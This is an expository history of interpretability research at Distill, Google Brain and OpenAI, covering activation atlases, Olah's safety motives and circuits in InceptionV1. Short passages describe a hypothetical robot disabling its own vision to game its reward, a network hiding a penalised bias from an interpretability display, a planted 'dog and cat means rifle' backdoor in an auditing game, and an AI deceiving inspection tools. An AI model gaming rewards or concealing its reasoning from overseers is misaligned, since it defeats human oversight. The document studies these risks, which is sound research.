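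The software mattered as much as the article. Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert wrote most of Lucid, the library used to make the pictures. Olah and Satyanarayan released it with notebooks that ran in a web browser, so readers could reproduce a figure by pressing a button, then change the code to try something new. By August 2018, more than 6,000 readers had opened notebooks attached to *Distill* articles, about 3% of those who viewed those articles. People could also use Lucid to make DeepDream art.

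### A map of a million activations

Building Blocks showed how InceptionV1 handled one photograph. Carter, Olah and three colleagues wanted an overview of everything a layer could represent. Pictures of single neurons were not enough for this, because neurons rarely act alone. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, they compared neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which tell a reader much less about English than its common words do. They made their maps as follows:

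1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through the network and, for each one, record the activations of all the channels in a layer at one random position. This gives a million lists of perhaps 512 numbers each.
2. Arrange the lists on a flat map with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar items close together.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the lists in each cell.
4. Make an optimised picture for each average, and label it with the class that its activations most support.

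The fourth step needed a different goal from ordinary feature visualization. If v is the average to reproduce and h is the activation list that the picture causes, the usual goal is to maximise h·v, which multiplies the matching entries and adds them up. The atlas team maximised

(h·v) × (cosine of the angle between h and v)ⁿ

With v = (1, 0) and n = 2, a picture that causes (4, 4) has h·v = 4 and a picture that causes (3, 0) has h·v = 3, so the first scores higher even though half of its activity is in the wrong channel. The new formula gives 4 × 0.5 = 2 for the first picture and 3 × 1 = 3 for the second, so the cleaner match scores higher. The team found the new formula helpful in practice.

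In the middle of the network, the atlas had regions for animal heads, fur, plants, text and water. Sand and water were separate there, and both supported the class "sandbar", but in the last layer they had merged into one picture. The team could also show only the cells that supported a particular class. For "fireboat", the cells in a middle layer showed windows, cranes and water, but the windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly.

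Comparing two classes in the atlas produced predictions about the network's behaviour. In one comparison, the "scuba diver" side contained something round, shiny and metallic that most strongly supported "steam locomotive". The team guessed that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks, and tried adding a matching picture to a photograph of a snorkeller. The baseball that changed the network's label from "grey whale" to "great white shark" came from the same kind of comparison. One detector appeared to respond both to red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Adding noodles to a frying pan was less effective at shifting the label towards "wok", which fits the noodles' position nearer the middle of that comparison.

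The team then tested ten patches, each on 1,000 photographs. The patches changed the classifier's answer to the predicted class about two times in five, or about half the time if the experimenters could pick the best corner and size. The team used patches of random noise as a control, in case a patch worked only by covering the original object. Other researchers had made far more effective patches by optimising the pixels, but that requires no understanding of the network. Here people used a map to guess what would fool the classifier and were often right, which is better evidence than a picture that merely looks convincing. Still, the team had picked its examples, used training photographs and tested only one network. It also warned that many comparisons revealed no such patch.

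The atlas had limits as a scientific instrument. The map depends on UMAP's settings and the grid size, and averaging within a cell can hide important features. Similar features appear in unrelated places on the maps of different layers. The authors seem to have most regretted that the atlas does not preserve how activations combine. It shows common mixtures of neurons but not their component parts. Researchers in the circuits work set out to find those parts and the weights between them.

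### Tools for thought

Carter had made interactive graphics at *The New York Times* before joining Google, and the journal worked in some ways like a newspaper graphics desk. Its steering committee included Mike Bostock, another former *Times* graphics editor. Packt identifies him as the creator of d3.js, a widely used tool for drawing charts on web pages. Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI announced with Brockman that he would serve on the committee too. Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor in 2018, came from data visualisation and human-computer interaction.

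These interests led to an idea that owed little to vision research or worry about AI. Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, started from the engineer Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposal that computers should extend human thinking. They objected to treating AI only as a way to hand problems over to a machine. People absorb inventions such as words, maps and algebra and then think with them, and Carter and Nielsen hoped that the representations inside neural networks could give people more such inventions.

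Their main example was a tool for designing fonts. A network trained on more than 50,000 fonts had learned to draw a character of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 numbers, from only 40 numbers. To make a font bolder, the tool changes those 40 numbers:

bolder font = font + strength × (average of bold fonts − average of ordinary fonts)

Thickening every line of a capital A would soon fill in its hole, so the tool lowers the crossbar to keep the hole open, as professional designers do. The network learned this rule from its examples. The direction for boldness resembles Been Kim's concept vector for stripes, but Kim used hers to test a network, while Carter and Nielsen used theirs to make fonts. They acknowledged that many of the network's fonts lost the tail of the capital Q, and that in some face-generating networks the direction for "smiling" also made faces look more feminine, because women smiled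 more often than men in the training photographs.

Carter and Nielsen accepted that machines might one day surpass people at most mental tasks, but their essay treats expanding human thought as worthwhile even then and doesn't dwell on danger. The interface designer Bret Victor, whose earlier essays had influenced *Distill*, responded to a draft by saying he was "opposed". Victor (2017) questioned, among other things, their claim that research on augmenting intelligence had often competed with AI for money and talent. They still thanked him and Daniel Dewey, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's grant for the prize.

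The idea reached AI safety researchers two years later. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who posts as evhub, summarised Olah's thinking for readers of the AI Alignment Forum. He included "microscope AI", the idea of training a network so that people can learn from what is inside it, instead of letting it act. Olah replied that any novelty belonged to "a separate intellectual community loosely clustered around Distill". He traced microscope AI largely to Carter and Nielsen's thinking and credited the term to Nick Cammarata, a colleague at OpenAI. He added that not everyone in that community shared his views on safety. In the same discussion, he explained why he thought it was possible to understand these networks, then called himself "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism".

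Olah was being modest and may have given away too much credit. But his account of the order of events holds up, because the essay appeared in 2017 and made no safety argument. *Distill*'s vocabulary also spread to the alignment community later. By 2020 the Alignment Forum had a page on distilling research, *Distillation & Pedagogy* (edited by Raemon, 2020), which quoted *Research Debt* at length.

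In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger also gave *Distill* a place in Olah's safety plans, describing it as an "adapter" that would let researchers earn ordinary academic credit for understanding models, and so shift machine learning away from chasing benchmark scores. This is hard to reconcile with the three reasons Olah gave in 2017. Olah endorsed the summary, but as a description of his "present views". It is good evidence of what he hoped in 2019 that *Distill* would do, but weaker evidence of why he founded it, although he had already co-written a paper on AI safety when he did so.

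### The 2021 hiatus

On 2 July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year break, which later became indefinite. The editors had also intended the journal to link traditional and online publishing, but they no longer believed that this worked. They thought that open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that the journal's existence did not sway conservative ones. They saw the real obstacle as the amount of work and the rare mix of scientific and design skill that such articles required.

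Several volunteers had burned out. Editors sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving an article and then had to decide whether to reject it. Those who helped enough to deserve co-authorship had a conflict of interest. Critics also complained that *Distill* published too many articles by its own editors. The complaint had some basis, since Olah co-wrote *Feature Visualization*, *Building Blocks* and the atlas article. The editors answered that few other people wanted to write this way and that they had held back several editors' articles to avoid the appearance of corruption.

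Distill's editors recommended that authors publish on their own websites, with informal review by colleagues. Article series already under way, including the circuits work on InceptionV1, could continue.

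## Safety motives at Google Brain and OpenAI, 2016 to 2020

Nine months before *Distill* launched, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who had neighbouring desks at Google Brain, published a paper about how AI systems might do harm by accident. Amodei, a physicist by training, later became chief executive of Anthropic. Their co-authors were Dan Mané, also of Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. The paper is good early evidence that someone central to interpretability was also working on AI safety, although only one line of it is about interpretability.

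### Accidents and a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined accidents as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (side effects).
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision (reward hacking).
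- It should throw out sweet wrappers but not somebody's phone, and it can't ask about every object (scalable oversight).
- It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- Strategies it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

A robot that breaks a vase does not cause a catastrophe, but it does act against its makers' intentions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that such problems would matter more as AI systems became more capable and autonomous. It mentioned the public debate about superintelligent machines but said that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively. It called for research that would help with both short-term and long-term risks.

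They had reasons to be restrained. In *Transcript*, an interview with Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum, Conn (2016) recalled watching all four of that summer's White House symposia on AI and hearing researchers insist that talks cover only short-term issues. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, where he complained that most earlier discussion of safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative".

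The founders of Anthropic looked back on the paper years later in a video, *Building Anthropic*. Amodei said he had started it to procrastinate from some other project, and that he and Olah wanted to connect an abstract subject to the machine learning of the day. Another speaker, almost certainly Olah, called it "almost a kind of political project". Many people did not take safety seriously, so the plan was to list problems that researchers would find reasonable and to recruit credible authors from several institutions. The speaker had talked to about 20 people at Google Brain to build support for publication, and no longer thought the paper had picked the right problems. (A machine-made transcript of Anthropic's video gives these remarks to the same voice that remembers sitting beside Amodei, but it seems to confuse that voice with someone else's in places.)

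Transparency appears near the end of the paper, in a list of related topics that also includes privacy and fairness. The entry is about how people can understand what complicated systems are doing, and it cites four works, all on visualising neural networks. Two were Olah's own, a 2015 blog post and the DeepDream announcement. The others were by Jason Yosinski, Anh Nguyen and their collaborators, whose methods later contributed to *Feature Visualization*. So even in a safety paper, the references on interpretability were mostly to work on image models. Elsewhere the paper discusses "goal transparency", meaning that an observer can tell from an agent's actions what it is trying to do, which doesn't require looking inside the network.

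Olah may still have seen a connection and left it out. A list meant to win over sceptics would favour problems that already had a literature, and little had been written on reverse engineering networks. But the 2016 paper was an excellent opportunity to present interpretability as a major answer to AI risk, and he did not take it, which makes it hard to see DeepDream, a year earlier, as part of a safety plan. Hase and Shen, reviewing the field in 2021, noted that interpretability had been a bullet point in the 2016 paper and had since grown into entire research directions in safety agendas.

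The two communities already overlapped. The paper's acknowledgements thank Quoc Le, whose team found the cat neuron, and Jeff Dean of Google, along with Holden Karnofsky and Daniel Dewey, both connected with Open Philanthropy. Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The acknowledgements also thank Google Brain for encouraging the paper's publication.

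Amodei had moved to OpenAI by July 2017, when 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) introduced him as a research scientist there. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary from the same month, he thought that the most valuable safety research also helped with present problems, and that people could work on it like any other area of machine learning. Someone with this view could do safety-motivated work that looked like ordinary research, so the lack of a safety argument in a technical paper is weak evidence of its authors' motives.

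### From 3D printers to the Clarity team

Olah knew people concerned with large-scale risks before he worked on neural networks. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, recorded in 2021, he recalled a dinner with Amodei and Karnofsky in 2012 or 2013. Amodei knew Karnofsky because he was donating an imprudent share of his student stipend to GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky had helped found. Olah was then designing free software for 3D printers, which he hoped might end scarcity. Karnofsky told him the work didn't seem valuable but would teach him useful skills.

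Olah said Karnofsky did not steer him towards machine learning. He had become interested in it separately, through a seminar that Michael Nielsen ran in Toronto while writing a textbook on neural networks. He was drawn to these networks because they could do things no human programmer knew how to make a computer do, and nobody knew what was happening inside them. By his account, curiosity came first, though he was already a founder of a safety-minded company when he gave it. If he were shaping the story to suit that job, he would probably have given safety a larger part. Memory is still unreliable on details, since Amodei was a graduate student when they met according to the podcast but a postdoc according to the video.

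Olah spent two years as an intern at Google Brain, which had about 30 people when he arrived. He tried a few times to talk to colleagues about effective altruism and thought they were "just confused" by him. He describes DeepDream purely in terms of his excitement. He dropped his other projects when he saw Alexander Mordvintsev's early results, then spent hours trying different layers and altering the method.

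Olah left Google for OpenAI in 2018. He had a strong and, in his word, idiosyncratic idea of how to do interpretability, and he wanted to build a group around it that would share its work publicly as it progressed. He and his supportive managers agreed that Google was probably not the best place for this. At OpenAI he founded the Clarity team, which studied circuits. OpenAI was a nonprofit with a safety team that Amodei had started, so the move brought Olah closer to people who worried about advanced AI. However, the reasons he gave in 2021 were about the freedom to run a particular kind of research group.

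When asked in the same interview why his current work mattered, he said he cared about understanding networks "for safety reasons" and also simply wanted to know how they worked. On his website, Olah describes his research as reverse engineering networks into algorithms that people can understand, and mentions safety only when describing Anthropic.

### Auditing a network before anyone uses it

The fullest account of how Olah connected interpretability to safety in these years is a November 2019 summary by Hubinger, written after a long exchange with Olah. Olah endorsed the summary, which lists four uses of interpretability in his order of importance.

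The first safety motive was auditing, in which developers would inspect what an AI system had learned before releasing it. If they found that it was pursuing a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they could throw it away and train another. Olah compared this to a mulligan, a second try at a bad shot in golf.

Existing tools could reveal problems, but often by luck, as when the activation atlas team found its baseball patch. The Clarity team wanted a method that would find problems reliably, and it measured progress with an "auditing game":

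1. One researcher takes a trained network and secretly changes it, for example so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle.
2. A second researcher receives only the altered network.
3. The second researcher has to work out exactly what was changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at examples of the network's mistakes.

The last rule prevents the auditor from finding the rifles by running thousands of photographs through the network. This restriction matters because the worst failures of an advanced system might not show up in any test its developers think to run. The game also has a known right answer, which most interpretability research lacks.

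It is easier than a real audit in at least one way, since the auditor knows that there is something to find. Hubinger added another limit, that auditing of this sort would help only as long as the AI was not actively trying to deceive the tools. He gave no results, and about a year later Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, was still asking how well the auditors had done. (Researchers ran such games on language models in 2025.)

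### Better design and the risk of faster progress

Olah's second use for interpretability was to let engineers design networks deliberately instead of trying many changes and keeping whatever raised the score. Zeiler and Fergus had wanted something close to this in 2013. Olah also saw a safety purpose in it, because engineers who understand why a system works should be better at predicting how it will fail. And if partial understanding became normal, people might become alarmed by what they still didn't understand, whereas someone who has only seen bridges made from piles of wood may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger one.

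One objection is that understanding AI better also makes it more powerful, sooner. In the comments on Hubinger's post, Raymond Arnold (Raemon) worried about a middle range in which people understand enough to build a very capable system but not enough to make it safe. Rohin Shah thought this gave too much weight to an indirect effect. He argued that in most of science and engineering, people build useful things that do what they want by understanding how the parts work, and he saw no reason to expect AI to be different.

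Olah accepted that there was a downside but did not think interpretability was speeding up AI yet, because trial and error was still more effective. He gave an example from InceptionV1, where the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place. This suggests that adding neurons there would make a network better at curvature. While his team was working this out, other people had added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes and produced much better networks. He wrote that he would be more cautious about the argument if interpretability were already accelerating AI. His best candidate for a practical success was an earlier article on checkerboard patterns in generated images, which had done more to make networks behave as their designers intended than to raise benchmark scores.

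Steven Byrnes, another commenter, thought that understanding one trained network was great for safety, while understanding why a design or training method works well mostly increased capability. Olah replied that many people expected the first kind of understanding to lead to the second. An ordinary experiment gives a researcher perhaps one or two bits of information about whether the network got better or worse, but looking inside the network could give far more.

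In 2018 he also interviewed machine learning researchers he respected at leading groups about what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them wanted steps they could take to improve their models. He gave no names or numbers, so this evidence is informal, but it fits the published vision papers. He expected interpretability to grow much faster once it could help people build better models, but it would then also start to increase capability. The mainstream motive that could bring in the most researchers therefore carried the greatest risk of causing the harm that worried the safety community.

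### Right answers for the right reasons

The third use was to let people give a network feedback on how it reached an answer. Published evidence of this idea predates Olah's move to OpenAI. Olah and Satyanarayan opened *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (March 2018) with three reasons to explain networks: gaining confidence about how they will behave in the real world, detecting bias and satisfying scientific curiosity. Later, in a passage that Hubinger quotes, they discussed goals that are hard to specify but that people might teach through feedback. Feedback on answers alone can miss a problem that rarely shows up during training. If people could also judge the network's reasoning through an interpretability display, they might train it to make the right decisions "for the right reasons".

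They added a warning in brackets. Training would then be optimising the network to look good in the display, and this "may lead to the model fooling us". The network would not need any intention to deceive. Suppose a network that recognises doctors in photographs gives extra credit to men, using a neuron with activation m, which is 1 for a man and 0 otherwise. People see this neuron in the display and penalise the network for using it. Training might remove the bias. But it might instead replace the neuron with two others:

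first neuron = t + m
second neuron = t

Here t measures some harmless texture and is usually about 10. If the next layer adds the first neuron's activation and subtracts the second's, it gets

(t + m) − t = m

and the bias is back at full strength. The images that most excite either neuron would mainly show the texture, so the display would look fine. Gradient-based training lowers the penalty by whatever route is available, and hiding the bias lowers it as much as removing the bias does.

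The article reports no experiment on this alignment concern. But the concern appeared in a journal article about an image classifier while Olah was at Google, which shows that people at Anthropic did not read the safety motive into the vision work only in hindsight. It took up a short passage in an article mostly about combining displays, which suggests that it was a small part of the research at the time.

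Hubinger connected this use with "model diffing", another of the team's projects, which aimed to compare the concepts that two networks use. A supervisor could compare successive versions of a network to follow how it changed during training.

### Microscopes instead of agents

The fourth use was microscope AI, which means learning from a network without letting it act. Hubinger reports that Olah complained that the safety community talked a lot about avoiding a dangerous race but seemed to have accepted that somebody had to build agents, AI systems that act in the world. A microscope also differs from an "oracle", which answers questions. Google Translate is like an oracle because it returns a translation. A microscope version would show people everything Google Translate had implicitly learned about languages.

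Commenters disagreed about what would make a microscope safe. Byrnes thought it mattered most that the system would not model the consequences of its own outputs, which would rule out manipulation. Ofer pointed out that developers have to train the network before they can look inside it, so the training has to be safe too. Olah believed that networks trained to act through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, could cause a much wider range of accidents than those trained to classify or predict.

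Filan reviewed the post about a year later and proposed Go as a test. Programs stronger than AlphaGo, the system that had beaten the best human players, were freely available, and people had learned a lot from their moves. As far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by examining the programs' internals. He was unsure whether this was because people hadn't tried.

Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents and was mostly betting on the other three uses, but he kept returning to the idea. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (80,000 Hours, 2021), he called it harder to achieve than the alternatives and "really beautiful". He said he found it sad to imagine a future in which AI is safe and people live happily in a world they no longer understand. Avoiding that future was part of why he did the work. This motive was neither purely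 safety nor purely curiosity, and it is close to Carter and Nielsen's hope of extending human thought.

### Aesthetics and optimism

In a reply to Ben Pace, Olah wrote that aesthetics probably motivated him more than optimism. Pace was comparing how researchers decide whether a problem is worth pursuing. He suggested that Olah kept making progress on understanding networks and saw no reason why it should stop, whereas the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor had tried and made little progress. The optimism in question was about whether the project would succeed, so Olah's remark is not necessarily an admission that safety was secondary, though it can sound like one.

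Olah thought this was a fair description of his optimism and defended it. Critics kept telling him that his methods would fail on some other kind of model, such as language or planning models. He considered this reasonable but pointed out that in 2013 nobody had expected so much progress on vision models either. His first three years or so had included many dead ends, such as visualising very small networks, and after DeepDream he had needed about two more years to see how to use it as a scientific tool. He added the remark about aesthetics only after this defence, explaining that he had been obsessed with the question for almost seven years and found even the partial answers beautiful.

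He was contrasting beauty with the expectation of success, and did not rank it above safety. But the remark is fairly strong evidence that the aesthetic motive was real, because he made it on a forum for alignment researchers, where safety would have been the most welcome answer.

When the host of the 2021 interview suggested that Olah had spent eight years contributing to the alignment problem "in one form or another", Olah replied that he did not have a very confident view of it. Looking back, he had often found that he had been thinking about it in the wrong way, and he preferred to study how actual systems might be unsafe. Olah's statements from those years don't support the host's description, which would make all his work since about 2013, including DeepDream, a safety project.

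### His colleagues

The motives of the people who did this work with him are much less clear. Not all of them shared his views on safety, so his motives as team leader should not be attributed to the whole team. According to Miller, curiosity motivated Mordvintsev in 2015, and Carter and Nielsen did not base their essay's argument on danger. Nick Cammarata's phrase "microscope AI" connects him to the safety discussion but does not explain why he studied image classifiers. Gabriel Goh, also on the Clarity team, answered a technical question in the discussion of Hubinger's post but said nothing about motive. Carter, Cammarata and Ludwig Schubert did not comment there.

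In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Dario Amodei later described the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic as "fairly empirically minded, exploration driven people" who also cared a lot about AI safety. That matches what Olah said about himself, but Amodei was describing people who had chosen to join a company focused on safety, and several of the vision researchers had not.

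### Doubts from the alignment community

Many alignment researchers doubted that interpretability could work on powerful systems at all. Olah believed it could, and Hubinger named this as one of Olah's biggest differences from them. Olah imagined translating a network into code that people could read, even if the result was as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system.

He also had a theory of how the difficulty of understanding models would change with their capability. Very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and use muddled ones instead. Concepts then become clearer as models improve, up to about human level, after which they stay clear but become increasingly alien. His evidence was that InceptionV1 was easier to understand than AlexNet, the network with which Krizhevsky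 had won the 2012 contest. Two image classifiers are weak evidence for a theory that extends past human ability. In Zimmermann's 2023 experiments, no newer vision model was easier for people to understand than InceptionV1, which counted against the claim that better models have clearer concepts, at least for single channels.

Filan had nominated Hubinger's post for an award because he thought its argument was underrated, but he was not persuaded on this point. He thought a network might use concepts that people find easy but store them in a form that is hard to recover, just as neuroscientists struggle to read simple ideas from the wiring of a human brain. The Clarity team had published its first circuits articles by the time of his review, but the work involved inspecting neurons and weights by hand, and he did not expect it to scale. He thought an outsider could be convinced only by deferring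 to the optimists.

Olah did not reply to Filan there, but he addressed the same objection in the 2021 interview and called it the main downside of circuits. The largest circuit his group had carefully understood had about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, several million times as many. He had several hopes for closing the gap, none of them yet demonstrated. Large models might be easier to understand in some respects. Recurring patterns could simplify a network, sometimes tenfold, because a researcher who has understood one rotated copy of a detector has largely understood the others. People might also pay for a lot of human labour if the stakes were high enough, or find larger structures that could be studied as wholes, as anatomists study organs. Even if nobody could understand a whole system, he thought researchers might be able to check whether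 it was being manipulative, or catch some fraction of its problems and so learn how common they were.

Pace argued that a bit more transparency does not necessarily make a system a bit more secure, because an attacker, or an AI working against its makers, needs only one weakness that the inspectors missed. Even translating the whole system into readable code might not be enough, since it is very hard to secure a large program that was not built with security in mind. He asked the Clarity team to explain where dangerous optimisation would enter a system and how transparency would let someone find and remove it. Nobody from the team answered him in that discussion.

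Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, asked what it would mean for a translation into code to be faithful to the network, and whether the team could test the idea on a toy network of 100 neurons. Goh replied that a faithful version should be able to replace the original network without affecting its final accuracy. The researchers could round weights or remove ones that made no difference, but they did not want a mere approximation. He wrote that the team was already working through a test on "a fairly sophisticated vision model".

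## Circuits in image models, 2020 to 2021

The Clarity team published its first account of reading algorithms from InceptionV1's weights in March 2020, in the *Distill* essay *Zoom In*. Most interpretability research at the time aimed for a simple explanation of a whole network. Olah and colleagues asked what people would find if they spent thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and weights instead, much as early biologists had put tissue under a microscope and found cells. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

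1. Features are the basic units of a network. A feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted mixture of the neurons in a layer, though in practice the team usually treated single neurons as features.
2. Weights join features into circuits, and people can work out what a circuit computes by studying its weights.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks.

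They modelled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them and the third was badly wrong, but the team thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might turn out to be wrong.

The claim about circuits is the easiest to test, since repeated wrong predictions about the effect of editing weights would count against it. The claim of universality would fail if careful comparisons showed that separately trained networks use different features for the same job, or join the same features with different weights. The claim about features is harder to refute, because if a neuron makes no sense, a defender can always say that the real feature lies along some other direction. A clear counterexample would be information that a network uses but that no direction captures.

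### A car detector with invented weights

One neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars. Window detectors excite it from the top of the patch of image it covers, and wheel detectors excite it from the bottom. In the real network, the connection from one detector to another is a grid of weights, one for each relative position. The example below has only two positions, and its weights are invented:

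| | Top of the patch | Bottom of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | +2 | −1 |
| Wheels | −1 | +2 |

The neuron adds up the weights for whatever is present, adds a constant of −3, and outputs zero if the total is negative.

| Picture | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Car, with windows above wheels | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| Car upside down | −1 − 1 − 3 = −5 | 0 |
| Bicycle, with wheels at the bottom | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
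| House, with windows at the top and bottom | 2 − 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 |

Neither windows nor wheels are enough alone, so the neuron computes something close to "windows above and wheels below". A researcher can test this reading by changing the constant from −3 to −1. The bicycle's total then becomes 2 − 1 = 1, so the neuron should start to respond to bicycles, and if it doesn't, the researcher has misread the circuit.

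All of this depends on knowing what the inputs are, so researchers had rarely looked at weights beyond the first layer. To solve this, the team labelled neurons with optimised pictures, as *Building Blocks* had done. In the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions, which nobody can follow without knowing what the variables store.

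### Ten neurons for curves

Almost everyone in the field accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that they contain real detectors for ears or faces. Curves fall in between and are easy to draw, so Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) used them to try to persuade the doubters. *Curve Detectors* is a long article about ten neurons in one early layer, each of which responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in a particular orientation. It defends four claims: that curves themselves, rather than something that tends to accompany them, make the neurons fire; that the neurons respond to many kinds of curve; that they have no important second function; and that together they cover every orientation.

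Optimised pictures came first. Every attempt to excite the neurons produced curves, even with the diversity term that had exposed other neurons' hidden interests. But an optimised picture shows only the top of a neuron's range, so the team also sampled photographs across the whole range for one of the ten. The strongest responses went to good curves and the weaker ones to flat or slightly rotated curves. Straight lines left the neuron close to its threshold, and curves facing the wrong way inhibited it. (This goes some way towards meeting the later objection from Geirhos's group about maxima.)

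Many of the photographs that activated the neuron most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been detecting clocks. To check, the team multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to the neuron. The neuron's output before the cut-off at zero is the sum of these products and a constant, so each product is the exact contribution of one activation. A saliency map across many layers only approximates such contributions. Pictures made from the contributions showed the curved rim of the clock.

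Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The labels matched strong activations well, but matched weak ones less closely. The neuron fired on only 11% of the image patches, usually weakly, and Cammarata had not noticed a curve in many of the patches that caused weak firing.

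The importance of this depends on how much weight to give the weak responses. The team weighted each activation level by its contribution to the neuron's average output. Suppose a neuron outputs 100 for 9% of patches, 900 for 1%, and 0 for the rest. The weak responses contribute 0.09 × 100 = 9 to the average and the strong ones contribute 0.01 × 900 = 9, so they count equally. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the real neuron's output.

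That leaves 45% for everything else, which is a lot for a neuron thought to have one function. The team attributed much of it to labelling errors, because the contribution pictures often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and suggested that in these cases the neuron detected curves better than a person. That may be true, but the argument is partly circular. The pictures come from the neuron's own inputs, many of which are simpler curve detectors, so they will tend to show curves whether or not an independent judge would find any. Cammarata also did all the labelling himself, and he reported seeing afterimages of curves after looking at hundreds of them.

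Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem, since whoever draws a curve knows its angle and radius. Simple drawings excited the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations above their average. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. Sharp corners produced a weaker response, which grew steadily as the team rounded them off. But barely visible changes in angle or radius could shift the response by several standard deviations, so the detectors are fragile in much the same way as whole classifiers.

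For the last claim, the team rotated photographs that excited one neuron. As that neuron's response weakened, the neuron tuned to the next angle responded more strongly, and the ten neurons covered most of the circle. But the plot had two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. *Curve Detectors* explains the gaps partly by pointing to other neurons that help fill them, each responding to curves at two quite different angles.

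### Writing the weights by hand

To learn how the network detects curves, which these experiments do not show, the team looked at the weights from the previous layer, which contains smaller and cruder curve detectors. The weights from one of these to a full curve detector facing the same way form a 5 by 5 grid, and the large positive ones lie along a curve. Small curves therefore excite the later neuron when they lie along its preferred curve and run in the right direction at that point. Small curves that face the opposite way inhibit it. The pattern of weights rotates with the angle the detector is tuned to.

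If this account is right, a person should be able to build a curve detector from it. Olah started with a network whose weights were all zero and set them by hand, and Cammarata extended the work for *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021). When they tested the handmade neurons on drawn curves of many sizes and angles, the neurons responded roughly as InceptionV1's did, but they were less reliable when colour and texture changed.

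The working copy is the best evidence in the series, because someone who had misunderstood the mechanism would be unlikely to produce one. It shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, but leaves open whether InceptionV1 also uses the same neurons for something else. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

Olah said the largest circuit his group had carefully understood contained 50,000 weights. Because the curve detectors are mostly rotated copies of each other, he estimated that there was about fifty times less to study for curves, which leaves the equivalent of roughly 1,000 weights.

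### Dog heads facing left and right

*Zoom In* also traces a larger circuit, which detects dog heads, through four layers. The network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, rather than responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. At each stage, the detectors in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other. Both pathways then excite another neuron, which responds to a dog's head facing either way.

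The weights also encode where the parts should be. A detector for a head with a neck responds only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. In the final step, the areas that excite the combined detector extend in different directions for the two kinds of head, so the snout ends up in the same place for both.

There is less evidence here than for curves. The team had not yet tested its interpretation by editing the weights, which it planned to do in a later article. It noted that information about eyes and fur also reaches the final detectors by more direct routes that skip the left and right pathways.

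### Why a car ends up in a dog detector

In the layer after the car detector, InceptionV1 surprisingly spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, although it could have formed another clean car detector. *Zoom In* calls such neurons polysemantic. Its other example is a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, which the 2017 article described.

Neurons with several meanings are a serious problem for anyone trying to interpret a network's weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them could represent any of 25 relationships, and the weight alone doesn't show which of them the network uses.

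The team's explanation was that the network saves neurons by making them share, a phenomenon it named superposition. A small invented example shows how sharing could work:

neuron 1 = poodle + car
neuron 2 = terrier + car
later car detector = max(0, neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1)

A car sets both neurons to 1, so the later detector outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A poodle alone gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and a terrier alone also gives 0. Two neurons therefore represent three features. This fails when a poodle and a terrier appear together, because the detector then outputs 1, as it would for a car. Sharing neurons therefore causes few errors only for things that rarely occur in the same place.

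The car circuit is good evidence against the rival explanation that networks mix cars with dogs because they cannot separate them, since InceptionV1 had already separated them one layer earlier. The circuit is weaker evidence that networks mix them to save neurons, because *Zoom In* reports no experiment that varies the number of neurons available.

### Debts to neuroscience and biology

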